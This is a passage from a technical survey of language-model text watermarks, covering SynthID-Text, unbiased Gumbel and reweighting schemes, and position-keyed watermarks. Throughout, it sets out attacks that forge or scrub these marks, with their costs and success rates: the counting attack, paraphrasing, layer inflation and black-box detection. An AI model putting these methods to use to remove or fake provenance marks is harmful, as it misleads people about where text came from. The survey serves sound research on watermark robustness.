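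The record covers only one reply, so if the same four tokens appear in another reply, the watermark is on again and favours the same continuations. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this somewhat reduces variety across replies. It also leaves the watermark exposed to the counting attack, which compares thousands of separate replies. A record covering many replies would reduce this exposure, but it would take more computation and switch the watermark off more often, making the text harder to detect.

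### Three ways to score a text

All three detectors rebuild the secret bits much as KGW's detector rebuilds the green list, but they combine them differently.

The mean score is the unweighted average of the bits from every token and every layer. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 layers has 6,000 bits. For unmarked text the average should be 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.0065 if the bits are independent. A threshold of 0.515 then gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

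The weighted mean counts early layers more heavily because they carry more of the signal. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that a plain mean dilutes this signal with the weaker late layers. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) uses weights that fall linearly from 10 for the first layer to 1 for the last. Even with weights, the expected score and its spread for unmarked text can be calculated exactly, and *TextSeal* does this to obtain a z-score like KGW's.

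The Bayesian detector calculates how much more likely the observed bits would be in marked text than in unmarked text. If C is 0.5 in some layer, a 1 multiplies the odds that the text is marked by 1.25, and a 0 multiplies them by 0.75. If C is 1, both multipliers are 1, so the layer doesn't affect the result. The detector can't measure C directly, so it learns from example texts how much choice usually remains at each layer. Google's open-source version classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

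This training improves detection but weakens the statistical guarantee, because the false positive rate now depends partly on whether new texts resemble the training examples. For the other two scores, the guarantee depends only on the assumption that the secret bits look random. Omidi and colleagues report that in Google's tests on 400-token texts from its Gemma 7B model, the Bayesian detector caught 85% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 73% for the best existing method.

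### Where Google uses it

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live Gemini replies and found no loss of quality based on users' feedback. By October 2024, Google was using it to mark text from Gemini and Gemini Advanced. At the time, Google DeepMind described the coverage as the Gemini app and web experience, which left out the API developers use to call the models from their own software.

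SynthID now also covers text from the Gemini API and from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's tools for developers. A staff member confirmed this on 19 August 2026 in the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, correcting their earlier reply that API text had no watermark. Google does not publish the date on which it switched the watermark on for each model.

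The developers in that thread wanted to know because the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marking of AI-generated text. Google signed the EU's code of practice on such marking in July 2026. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names SynthID among the company's transparency tools.

The public still can't check text for the watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page offers a detector for images, video and audio. Google staff confirmed in the forum thread that no public tool covers text from Google's hosted models, although the company is developing text support for a Google Cloud service. The open-source detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

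An attacker can collect marked text in bulk much more easily from an API than from a chat window. But without a detector to query, the attacker can't tell which forgeries have worked.

### The counting attack, unchanged

In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024), Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich tested whether the counting attack transfers directly to SynthID-Text by running it without adaptation. Two of the three had designed the attack.

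The SynthID-Text test used the same setup as the original forgery tests: 30,000 replies from a watermarked Llama model, forgeries written by Mistral 7B, the same quality check and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector was the weighted mean detector for SynthID-Text.

The researchers treated SynthID-Text as a green-red scheme with three changes: a larger context, a tournament in place of the fixed bonus, and caching. They added the changes one at a time to find out which made a difference.

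| Scheme | Marked replies collected | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard green-red schemes | 30,000 | Above 80% |
| Green-red with a larger context | 30,000 | 15% |
| Larger context and tournament | 30,000 | 9% |
| Larger context, tournament and caching (SynthID-Text) | 30,000 | 4% |
| SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15% |
| SynthID-Text with the Bayesian detector | 90,000 | 5% |

Most of the protection came from the larger context, which any green-red scheme could adopt. It is slightly unclear how much the context grew, because Jovanović and colleagues label their starting point as a scheme with h = 3, but its figures match those for KGW-Soft in the original stealing paper, where h is 1. If the label is a mistake, the context grew from one token to four, and a shortage of data for each context would produce such a steep fall.

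The tournament cut the attack's success from 15% to 9%. Adding it to the short-context scheme had a larger effect, cutting success from 82% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the attack does worse because it implicitly assumes an equal boost for every green token. It gives tokens graded scores but caps the highest ones, which does no harm when all boosts are equal. In a tournament, the cap hides the difference between a token that the key boosts slightly and one that it boosts strongly.

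That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The original green-red tests used a strong watermark (δ = 4), and tournament sampling has no equivalent setting. Forgery may have failed more often partly because the signal was weaker. An attack rebuilt to estimate the degree of each preference would help test the explanation.

Caching reduced success to 4% because some tokens in every reply now came from the model's ordinary probabilities, which left the attacker with less useful data. When the attacker compensated by collecting 90,000 replies, success returned to 15%, the same as for the green-red scheme that had only the larger context.

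The researchers describe spoofing at this scale as possible but much more costly, though 90,000 replies would cost only about $126 at January 2024 prices. The lack of a public text detector may be a bigger obstacle. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who could test five forgeries at a 15% success rate would have a 56% chance of finding one that passed. Without a detector, the attacker would have to publish a forgery without knowing whether it would pass.

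Switching to the Bayesian detector reduced the attack's success rate from 15% to 5%. This detector is trained to distinguish the model's watermarked text from unmarked human writing, so it responds to the model's style as well as the watermark, and a forgery written by Mistral lacks Llama's style. The defence might be weaker against an attacker whose model resembled the target, but the experiment used only one attacking model.

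Some forgeries that pass the detector can still be exposed. Jovanović and colleagues examined 2,000 attempts with a second test that looks for traces of a learned watermark. Given enough text in total, the test reliably separated forgeries from genuine output, and its false positive rate matched the intended rate. A provider would probably need to gather several suspicious texts from the same source to use it. The researchers did not determine whether a forger could avoid these traces, or do better by training a model on marked output. A later attack called DITTO used that training method.

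The attack, which was built for green lists, transferred directly but only partially to SynthID-Text. It learned enough to forge some output, though far less than it learned about KGW. The larger context and caching raised the amount of data needed, and the tournament fit the attack's scoring poorly, but no part of the scheme made the hidden preferences unlearnable. The 15% figure is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since the researchers did not tune their method for this scheme or try more than 90,000 replies.

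### Paraphrasing alone removes it

Scrubbing gave the opposite ranking. The researchers again followed the original set-up and ran DIPPER on watermarked texts of about 1,000 tokens. The table repeats two of the original green-red results for comparison.

| Scheme | Scrubbed, paraphraser alone | Scrubbed, with stolen information |
|---|---|---|
| SelfHash | 2% | 90% |
| KGW-Soft | 26% | 85% |
| SynthID-Text | Above 90% | Nearly 100% |

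An ordinary paraphraser was enough to remove the SynthID-Text watermark, whereas the attacker needed the stolen rule to remove SelfHash. Almost all of the attack's success against SynthID-Text therefore came from paraphrasing, which doesn't exploit any particular scheme. Stealing the rule added a small gain, which is consistent with direct transfer but only weak evidence for it, because paraphrasing alone left so little of the watermark to remove.

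The four-token context explains much of the fragility. The detector recovers the right bits only if a token and the four before it all survive. If an editor replaced 20% of tokens at random, a run of five would survive 33% of the time. With a context of one token, the detector would need a run of only two, which would survive 64% of the time.

The results of Jovanović and colleagues don't establish their claim that the longer context causes the biggest loss of robustness. Adding the tournament to the short-context scheme also pushed scrubbing success above 90%, without any change in context size. When several changes each bring the result close to its maximum, it is hard to tell which matters most. The tournament may be more sensitive to rewriting, as the researchers suggest, or its signal may have been weaker than that of a green list with δ = 4.

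In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, Google also reports that paraphrasing reduced the SynthID-Text detector's AUC to about 0.7 on texts of 1,000 tokens. Google tells developers that the watermark survives cropping, small edits and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. It adds that the scheme was not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries.

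### Why the test for green lists still fires

Someone who can't forge a watermark may still be able to detect it. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents a separate test for each main family of watermarks, using carefully chosen prompts to the model. The green-red test checks whether the model's preference between words changes with the preceding words in a way that ordinary language use would not explain, and whether that preference stays the same each time the same preceding words recur.

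SynthID-Text's boosts vary in size, but they are fixed for a given context and key. The test doesn't need to sort tokens into green and red, so it works even though SynthID-Text has no green list. On Gemma 7B, the median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such a consistent pattern. The tests for other watermark families found nothing, as the researchers expected.

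Caching makes the test harder but doesn't prevent it. For ordinary green-red schemes, a tester can safely assume a context longer than the real one. With SynthID-Text, an overestimate makes the true context recur within a reply, which turns the watermark off, so the tester has to find the exact context size first. Remembering contexts across many replies would make the test harder still, but it would also make the watermark less detectable, as described above.

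Spoofing is harder than testing for a watermark because it requires knowing the preferences in many more contexts. A presence test succeeds if it finds a consistent preference in a few contexts the tester chooses. To spoof the watermark, a forger needs to know the preferences in most of the contexts that come up in a new text, and there are far too many four-token contexts to observe.

The same researchers found no sign of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which matched Google's account at the time. Google has since said that it now watermarks API text.

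### Adding layers to the tournament

Omidi and colleagues study a weakness that KGW doesn't have, because it comes from the number of tournament layers. Using a normal approximation, they prove that the mean score first improves and then deteriorates as layers are added.

The signal from each layer is proportional to 1 − C. Once the earlier layers have narrowed the choice to one token, C reaches 1 and further layers add no signal. Their bits are random, but the plain mean still includes them. If the total signal stays fixed while the number of layers quadruples, the number of random bits also quadruples and z falls by half. With enough layers, the detector flags marked text no more often than unmarked text.

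The Bayesian score avoids this because it gives an uninformative layer no weight. Omidi and colleagues prove that its detection rate never falls as layers are added, but eventually levels off. Their proofs do not cover the weighted mean, which was the detector in the main ETH Zurich tests.

In the experiments on Gemma 7B, at a false positive rate of 1%, the mean score detected 4% of marked texts with one layer, 88% with 28, and only 1% with 100. A drop is consistent with the theorem, but this one is too large for dilution to explain. If layers after the 28th added only noise, z would fall by a little under half, and the detector should still have caught about a third of the texts.

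This part of the work is mainly a warning to designers, because the provider chooses the number of layers and an outsider can't add layers that the detector will count. Google's usual 30 layers is close to the best value in the experiment.

The paper's "layer inflation" attack therefore has to work differently. The attacker samples the next token from the watermarked model many times for the same context, then runs an extra tournament among the samples in which the rarer token wins each match. With ten extra layers, this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 samples for every token of the final text.

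Omidi and colleagues started with 1,000 prompts whose replies the mean-score detector had correctly identified as watermarked. After the attack, the detector identified 13% to 16% of the replies, depending on the model. The average score fell from 0.548 to 0.494, below the detection threshold of 0.510.

The attack lowers the score by choosing tokens that the marked model seldom picks, which tend to be the ones the key disfavours. Like the counting attack, it relies on a preference that persists when the context recurs, but it measures that preference afresh at each step instead of building a table. Dilution can't explain the fall below 0.5, since it could only bring the score down towards 0.5. Extra layers with random bits would not have lowered the score at all, because they are unbiased and the detector would still be reading the original 30.

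For the same reason, the theorem about the Bayesian score does not show that the score would withstand this attack. Omidi and colleagues measured the attack only against the mean score. A text that systematically avoids favoured tokens would probably get a low score from any detector that looks for them.

The method also lowers text quality, but Omidi and colleagues report no quality scores for the altered texts. A token can be rare because the key makes it less likely or because it makes little sense in the sentence, and the attacker can't tell which. They note that their rule is a good approximation only when many tokens are about equally likely. The text length is also in doubt. They give it as 100 tokens, for which their formula puts the threshold at 0.521, but a threshold of 0.510 would fit texts of about 450 tokens.

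*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, version listed by ICLR) claims in its abstract that the attack can "completely break" SynthID-Text. The evidence supports the narrower claim that heavy resampling can defeat the mean score when text quality is ignored.

The attack is "black-box" in that it needs no key, token probabilities or detector, but the attacker must be able to stop the model after one token, return to exactly the same point and draw again. A single 200-token text would take about 205,000 draws, more than twice the number of replies in the largest ETH Zurich test.

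Someone using the Gemini app has no such access, because the app returns whole replies. A developer with API access could limit replies to one token and pay for the repeated queries, but would also need the API to continue a half-written reply from an exact point. People who run an open model themselves, as Omidi and colleagues did, have all the access they need, but they could switch the watermark off. For anyone else, a paraphraser is a far cheaper way to remove the watermark and needs no further queries to the watermarked model.

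## Unbiased watermarks keyed to the preceding words

Tournament sampling makes it hard to see exactly what an attacker can learn from an unbiased watermark. Aaronson and Kirchner's Gumbel scheme, Hu and colleagues' Unbiased Watermark, and DiPmark are older schemes that also take their random values from a secret key and the last few tokens, but their rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

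### Choosing the token with the highest keyed score

Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme feeds the last few tokens and the key into a hash function, which returns a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model then writes the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's ordinary probability. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which shrinks r, so the model writes it only if its r is very close to 1.

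Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%. If their r values are 0.5 and 0.9, their scores are 0.5^(1/0.9) = 0.46 and 0.9^10 = 0.35, so the sampler picks the likelier token. If the rarer token's r were 0.95, its score would be 0.60 and the sampler would pick it instead.

When the r values are random, this rule picks each token with exactly its original probability.

1. The token scores below x if its r is below x^p, which has probability x^p. The density of its score at x is the derivative of this, p·x^(p−1).
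2. Another token with probability q scores below x with probability x^q. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so all of them score below x with probability x^(1−p).
3. Multiplying the two gives the density of winning with a score of x, which is p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p) = p.
4. This is the same for every x, so the total chance of winning, over all x from 0 to 1, is p.

The name comes from an equivalent description, in which the key determines a noise value from the Gumbel distribution for each token, and the model picks the token with the highest sum of noise and log-probability.

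The detector doesn't have access to p, so it uses only the r value of each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, each term averages 1. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen token is the one with the larger r, and its term averages 1.5. A marked passage of 200 such choices would score 300 on average, while an unmarked passage of the same length would score 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. If only one token is possible, it is chosen whatever its r is, so its term averages 1, as in unmarked text.

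### Shuffling the vocabulary and moving probability

Hu and colleagues' Unbiased Watermark comes in two versions. In both, the tokens' probabilities lie end to end along a line from 0 to 1. In δ-reweight, the key picks one point on the line and the model writes the token found there. A token with probability p covers a share p of the line, so a random point lands on it with probability p. (This δ has nothing to do with KGW's bonus.)

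In γ-reweight, the key determines the shuffled order in which the tokens are laid out along the line. The scheme removes the probability in the first half of the line and doubles it in the second half, and the model draws from the result. DiPmark is a gentler version with a setting α between 0 and 0.5. It removes the probability in the first α of the line, doubles it in the last α and leaves the middle unchanged. With α = 0.5, it is the same as γ-reweight.

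The table works this out for three tokens in two opposite orders.

| Scheme | Order on the line | Token A (50%) | Token B (30%) | Token C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-reweight | A, B, C | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| γ-reweight | C, B, A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | A, B, C | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.4 | C, B, A | 90% | 10% | 0% |

For each scheme, the two rows average to the original 50%, 30% and 20%. The same is true for any set of probabilities, because every order is as likely as its reverse. Reversing the line moves whatever was at the start to the end, so the reverse order doubles any piece of probability that the first order removes.

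The two schemes differ more in detection. Hu and colleagues' detector needs the model's probabilities and, ideally, an approximate copy of the prompt, as Schäfer and colleagues point out. DiPmark's detector needs only the key and the text.

### Unbiased over all keys, biased under one

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PURA*, propose an unbiased watermark that also carries a short message, such as a user's identity. Reviewing earlier attacks, they write that the counting attack and De-Mark need a token preference that persists across samples, so they "do not apply to distribution-preserving watermarks". They do mention an attack on the unbiased scheme from Kuditipudi and colleagues, in which the random numbers depend on position. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes estimating that scheme's secret key from a few samples.

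The premise about persistence is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a property that holds across keys need not hold for a single key. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines an unbiased scheme as one that follows the model's distribution when its random numbers are truly random. With one fixed key, the numbers repeat whenever a context does, so they aren't truly random. The unmodified counting attack forged SynthID-Text, which Guo and colleagues themselves list as distribution-preserving, in up to 15% of attempts.

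If the language model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, both exponents in the Gumbel scheme are 2, so the scheme chooses the token with the larger r. The r values are fixed for a given context and key, so the same token is chosen 100% of the time instead of 50%. Its frequency ratio is therefore 2, and the other token's is 0. Over all keys, each token would be chosen half the time and both ratios would average 1, but the attacker's text comes from only one key.

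The same calculation for γ-reweight also gives 2 and 0, because each token fills exactly half the line. DiPmark with α = 0.4 gives 1.8 and 0.2. KGW with δ = 2 gives about 1.76 and 0.24 when one token is green and the other red. In this example, the unbiased schemes shift the odds slightly more than KGW.

With more tokens, the Gumbel scheme can shift their probabilities much further. If a token with a 10% chance wins, its ratio is 10, compared with 2.8 under KGW in the earlier example. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the scheme as one in which each key puts all the probability on a single token and only averaging over keys restores the original distribution. γ-reweight and DiPmark can at most double a token's probability, so their ratios cannot exceed 2.

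Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *More Haste, Less Speed*. For any unbiased scheme, knowing the key cannot, on average, increase the entropy (uncertainty) of the next token. For two equally likely tokens, the entropy falls from one bit to zero under both the Gumbel scheme and γ-reweight.

The pattern above is derived from theory, and real text follows it less closely. The r values depend only on the last few tokens, but the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. Suppose two tokens have r values of 0.6 and 0.8. If they are equally likely, the watermark picks the second. If an earlier sentence makes the first four times as likely as the second, the scores become 0.53 and 0.33, and the watermark picks the first. An attacker who pools many replies would therefore see tokens with high r values appear too often, but not in the exact 2 and 0 pattern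 derived above.

### Key collisions

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, examine what happens when random values repeat. They call the secret key combined with the preceding words a "watermark key", and a collision occurs when the same watermark key recurs. They distinguish three levels of unbiasedness: for a single token, for a whole reply, and for any number of replies taken together. The Gumbel scheme and Hu and colleagues' method reach the whole-reply level if they use caching.

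No detectable watermark can reach the highest level once keys collide. Wu and colleagues prove that a watermark preserves the distribution over many replies only if it leaves the probabilities unchanged under every key, which leaves nothing to detect. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for repeated queries of one prompt. The detector and the counting attack both rely on a fixed link between context and preferred tokens, so a designer can't remove that link entirely and still detect the watermark. But the theorem doesn't determine how many samples an attacker would need.

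A provider could try to avoid collisions by using many secret keys. The detector would then have to try each key, and each extra key adds a chance of a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per key, 100 keys would raise the overall rate to about 10%, and 1,000 keys would raise it to about 63%. The provider could offset this with a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more marked text.

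Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of collisions. They generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each prompt's average scores with the unmarked model's. The table shows the gap in perplexity for summaries and in BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference. Larger gaps mean the marked model behaves less like the unmarked one.

| Scheme | Gap in perplexity | Gap in BLEU |
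|---|---|---|
| Unmarked model, compared with itself | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| γ-reweight | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Gumbel | 1.89 | 5.64 |
| KGW, δ = 1 | 0.55 | 1.47 |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 2.08 | 3.78 |

By this measure, the Gumbel scheme differs from the original model about as much as a standard KGW watermark does, and more on translation. Much of this difference is probably because the scheme is deterministic. The same prompt and key always produce the same reply, so averaging over 100 replies just gives the score of one text. γ-reweight draws at random from the half of the probability it keeps, so its replies vary and their average score stays close to the original model's.

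Under the Gumbel scheme, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times learns no more than from sending it once, and needs varied prompts to see new contexts. The scheme is therefore not necessarily the easiest to steal, despite its large gap.

A designer can trade some detectability for a smaller bias. Wu and colleagues' beta-watermark keeps a share β of the probability in the first half of the line instead of removing it all. With β = 0.2, the ratios for two equally likely tokens move closer to 1, from 2 and 0 to 1.6 and 0.4. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector then catches only 59% of marked texts, compared with 90% when β = 0.

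### What limits an attacker

An attacker can learn only from contexts that occur, and learns most when several next tokens are plausible. Wu and colleagues measure how much probability the key moves, on average. For the Gumbel scheme, this is 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities, which gives 0.9 for ten equally likely tokens, 0.5 for two, and 0.02 when one token has a 99% chance. For γ-reweight, it is 0.5 in the first two cases and at most 0.01 in the third. Long phrases that recur often, such as "on the other", tend to have predictable continuations, so the contexts an attacker sees most may be the least informative.

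Context size matters here for the same reason as in KGW. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* reports that Hu and colleagues' method and DiPmark commonly use a context of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that allows about 3 × 10²³ contexts, and most of those an attacker does see would appear only once or twice.

Under the Gumbel scheme, however, a single sighting can be very informative. If a token had a 10% chance and the model wrote it, its r value averages 0.91, and the detector's term for it averages 2.9 instead of 1. Under KGW, even five sightings often don't show whether a token is green. The unmodified counting attack would lose this information because it discards ratios based on very few observations. An adapted attack could keep it, but it would reveal little beyond which token won in that exact context.

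If the cache covers only a single reply, as in SynthID-Text, the preferences remain exposed across replies. A cache shared by all users would limit each context to one watermarked use until the provider cleared the cache, but it would also weaken the watermark on average.

Some providers might not want even the single-reply cache. *TextSeal*, Meta's watermark based on the Gumbel scheme, leaves it out of its main evaluations because repeats are rare within a reply when the context is three tokens or more. Repetition can also help detection. He and colleagues tested Gumbel-marked texts of 400 tokens written at a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely words and repeat itself more. The best standard detector missed 15% of them, while a chi-squared test, which compares the whole spread of r values with what chance would produce, missed 3%. He and colleagues attribute the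 chi-squared test's advantage at low temperature to repetition.

TextSeal makes the output less deterministic by choosing between two secret keys at random for each token. If it uses them equally, both keys select the same token in half of all contexts with two equally likely tokens, and the ratios there remain 2 and 0. In the other half, they select different tokens and both ratios return to 1. The counting attack would then find a usable preference in about half as many contexts. These figures are derived from the rule rather than measured.

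### Testing for a watermark without the key

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* provides the best evidence that these preferences exist in practice. Its green-red test was the one that detected SynthID-Text. Two other tests cover schemes that the green-red test would miss.

The fixed-sampling test for Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme counts how many different replies a model gives to the same prompt. An unmarked model asked for 1,000 long, open-ended replies should give 1,000 different ones. If the scheme can start from only 256 places in its secret sequence, the model should give about 251 different replies on average.

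The cache test is for Hu and colleagues' method and DiPmark with caching switched on. The tester asks the model to choose between two words, first in a context that is already in the cache and then in the same context after the cache has been cleared. In the first case, the watermark is off and the model follows its ordinary probabilities. In the second, the key makes one of the words more likely. A clear difference in how often the model chooses that word in the two cases reveals the cache.

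The table lists the cost of each test at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices in November 2024. The last column shows the share of runs in which the test detected the target watermark at a 5% significance level, across various settings on five Llama and Mistral models.

| Test | Queries | Cost | Watermark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-red | 8,000–9,000 | $2.43 | 54–100% |
| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | $0.28 | 100% |
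| Cache | 150 | $0.10 | 56–100% |

On models without a watermark, the tests gave false positives in 0% to 10% of runs, depending on the model and temperature. The green-red test was less dependable on Qwen2-7B, where it missed the watermark in two of eight settings. None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The most useful result on stealing comes from a side experiment with the cache switched off, in which δ-reweight, γ-reweight and DiPmark all triggered the green-red test, with p-values of 0.000 on each of three models. The test detects only the kind of persistent preference that Guo and colleagues say unbiased schemes lack. Under the paper's classification, the Gumbel scheme belongs to both the green-red and fixed-sampling families because its preferences depend on context and its output is deterministic.

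As with SynthID-Text, detecting the watermark is much easier than stealing it. The green-red test uses about 900 queries for each of nine contexts and tracks the model's choice among only four words. At that rate, mapping 10,000 contexts would take about nine million queries and still leave out the rest of the vocabulary. The cache test gives a forger even less to reuse, because it shows only that two sets of probabilities differ in a context built around a random string, which no ordinary text would contain.

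Detection can make stealing easier, though. In the paper's experiments, the same data distinguished DiPmark from δ-reweight every time, and another 5,000 queries revealed the context size of simple green-red schemes. The counting attack has to use that same context size.

A provider can make its watermark harder for outsiders to detect by leaving it out after predictable text. The paper tests this on the Gumbel scheme, applying the watermark only when the preceding tokens were surprising enough. As the surprise threshold rose, the outsider's test weakened faster than the provider's detector. This might also make the watermark harder to steal, since predictable phrases recur most, but the experiment measured only detection.

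### Stealing an unbiased watermark

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They scrubbed Hu and colleagues' watermark and also tried to forge it, using the γ-reweight version. The attacker collected 10,000 watermarked replies of 400 tokens each and wrote the forgeries with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the range of results across two target models and two sets of prompts.

| Scheme | Attack | AUC | Accepted at 1% false positives |
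|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Counting attack | 0.74–0.77 | 6–19% |
| KGW | Adaptive Stealing | 0.89–0.92 | 36–48% |
| Unbiased | Counting attack | 0.68–0.71 | 5–9% |
| Unbiased | Adaptive Stealing | 0.76–0.80 | 18–20% |

Both attacks transferred directly, and both did better against the unbiased watermark than against SynthID-Text, where at most 13% of forgeries passed. The counting attack had low acceptance rates under both KGW and the unbiased watermark. Its forgeries scored 14% to 18% of the average for genuine text under KGW and 11% to 16% under the unbiased watermark, so by that measure being unbiased gave little extra protection against this attack. It seems to have given more protection against Adaptive Stealing, whose forgeries scored about 30% or more of the genuine average under KGW but 19% to 23% under the unbiased watermark.

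A further experiment supports the fixed-key explanation. Forgeries of the unbiased watermark had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.54, close to guessing, when the attacker counted only how often each word appeared overall. The AUC rose to 0.70 when the attacker counted what followed each run of three tokens. Each context shuffles the vocabulary afresh, so the shifts in word probability cancel out when contexts are pooled, much as they do when averaged over keys, and reappear when the attacker separates the contexts.

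An older attack, which tallies only the words that follow 181 common English words, did no better than guessing on the unbiased watermark. This result is weak evidence about unbiased schemes, because the attack also failed on KGW in the same tests.

These results could overstate the danger, because Zhang and colleagues describe the watermark without a cache, and a cache would probably have made it harder to forge. The results could also understate the danger, because the forgeries came from Qwen, the weakest of the five models they tried against KGW and the only one they tried on the unbiased watermark.

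No one appears to have published a test of the counting attack, or of an attack rebuilt around r values, on the Gumbel scheme keyed to preceding words. The same is true of DiPmark, but γ-reweight is DiPmark at its strongest setting, so the result above should carry over at least in part. *TextSeal* reports that a student model trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of its Gumbel-based watermark, but training a model is a different way to learn a watermark than counting words. For the Gumbel scheme, the case against Guo and colleagues' claim therefore rests on derivation. Under a fixed key, the preference certainly exists and is stronger in any one context than KGW's, but no one has measured how many replies an attacker would need to forge the watermark.

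## Watermarks keyed to position in the text

The Gumbel scheme, Unbiased Watermark and SynthID-Text all favour the same continuations whenever the same words recur, so an attacker can look for the pattern by counting continuations. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) removes this dependence on the preceding words. The provider draws a secret sequence of random values once, and each token of a reply uses the next entry. After the last entry, the sequence starts again. Most of the paper's experiments use a sequence of 256 entries.

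One motive for keying watermarks to position was text quality. When the researchers keyed the Gumbel rule to the preceding token and asked a chat model for lists, the same comma or line break came before every item, so the rule kept picking the same next word and the lists degenerated into repetition. Even when the rule was keyed to the preceding four tokens, some replies were noticeably repetitive.

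### Two ways to use the sequence

Exponential minimum sampling (EXP) uses the Gumbel rule with a different source of randomness. Each entry in the sequence holds a random number r for every token in the vocabulary, and the model writes the token with the largest r^(1/p). With 256 entries and a vocabulary of 50,000, the key is a table of 12.8 million numbers.

Inverse transform sampling (ITS) needs a much smaller key, consisting of one number u between 0 and 1 for each position and a single secret ordering of the vocabulary. Like Hu and colleagues' δ-reweight, ITS lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose interval contains u. ITS arranges the tokens in the secret order. If tokens A, B and C come in that order and have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, B covers the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, so a u of 0.6 selects B.

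Both variants are unbiased, for the same reasons as the Gumbel scheme and δ-reweight.

If every reply began at the first entry, the same prompt would always produce the same reply, so the provider starts each reply at a random place in the sequence. A prompt can then produce at most 256 different replies, few enough that an outsider can notice the limit by counting them, as the fixed-sampling test does.

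The guarantee of unbiasedness covers a single reply of up to 256 tokens. The model reuses entries across replies, and any two 200-token replies must share some. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate that T replies of m tokens stay nearly indistinguishable from ordinary output only if the sequence is much longer than mT², which for ten replies of 100 tokens means much longer than 10,000 entries. They still recommend a short sequence, such as 256 entries, because it makes detection faster and they saw no loss of quality.

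### Detection by alignment

The detector has the sequence but not the position in it where the reply started, and someone may have cut the opening, so it tries the text against every starting position and keeps the best fit. For EXP, it measures fit with a sum of −ln(1 − r), like the Gumbel detector's. For ITS, it measures the gap between u and the token's place in the secret order, both scaled from 0 to 1. In unmarked text this gap averages 0.33. When the watermarked model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the gap averages 0.23 over all possible orders, because a low u always selects the earlier token.

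The best of 256 fits will look fairly good for any text, so the detector repeats the search with freshly drawn sequences that have no connection to the text and compares the results. The p-value is the share of all the sequences, including the real one, that fit at least as well as the real one. With 5,000 fresh sequences, it can't fall below 0.0002. Kuditipudi and colleagues also put a demonstration detector online that used only 100, so its lowest possible p-value was about 0.01.

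A longer sequence makes detection slower but only slightly less accurate. Detection time grows in proportion to the number of entries. With 4,096 entries instead of 64, the detector needs only 4 to 8 more tokens of text for EXP, and 10 to 20 more for ITS, to reach roughly the same median p-value.

Keying to position also makes the watermark hard to damage, because replacing a token spoils only that token's score. If an editor replaced 20% of tokens at random, 80% would keep their signal, compared with 33% under SynthID-Text's four-token context. Insertions and deletions would misalign the text with the key, so the EXP-edit and ITS-edit detectors can skip a token or a key entry when that improves the match.

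Kuditipudi and colleagues reliably detected EXP text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at p ≤ 0.01 from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. ITS needed two to three times as much text. Detection was much weaker on Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers leave less choice of words. Its replies had a median length of around 100 tokens, and only about 25% of them reached p ≤ 0.01. KGW with δ = 2 did better on Alpaca-7B, largely because its bonus makes the model's text less predictable.

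### Why counting by context finds little

Suppose the secret sequence has only four entries, and "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely after "a cup of". EXP then picks whichever word has the larger r.

| Entry | r for "tea" | r for "coffee" | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | tea |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | coffee |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | coffee |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | tea |

Replies start at random entries, so each entry is used equally often to choose the word after "a cup of". In the counting attack, "tea" therefore makes up half of the words counted after this phrase, as in unmarked text, and its frequency ratio is 1. The ratio would be 2 or 0 if the preceding words determined r. The preference is just as strong here, since entry 1 always produces "tea", but the attacker can see it only by knowing which entry was used for each word.

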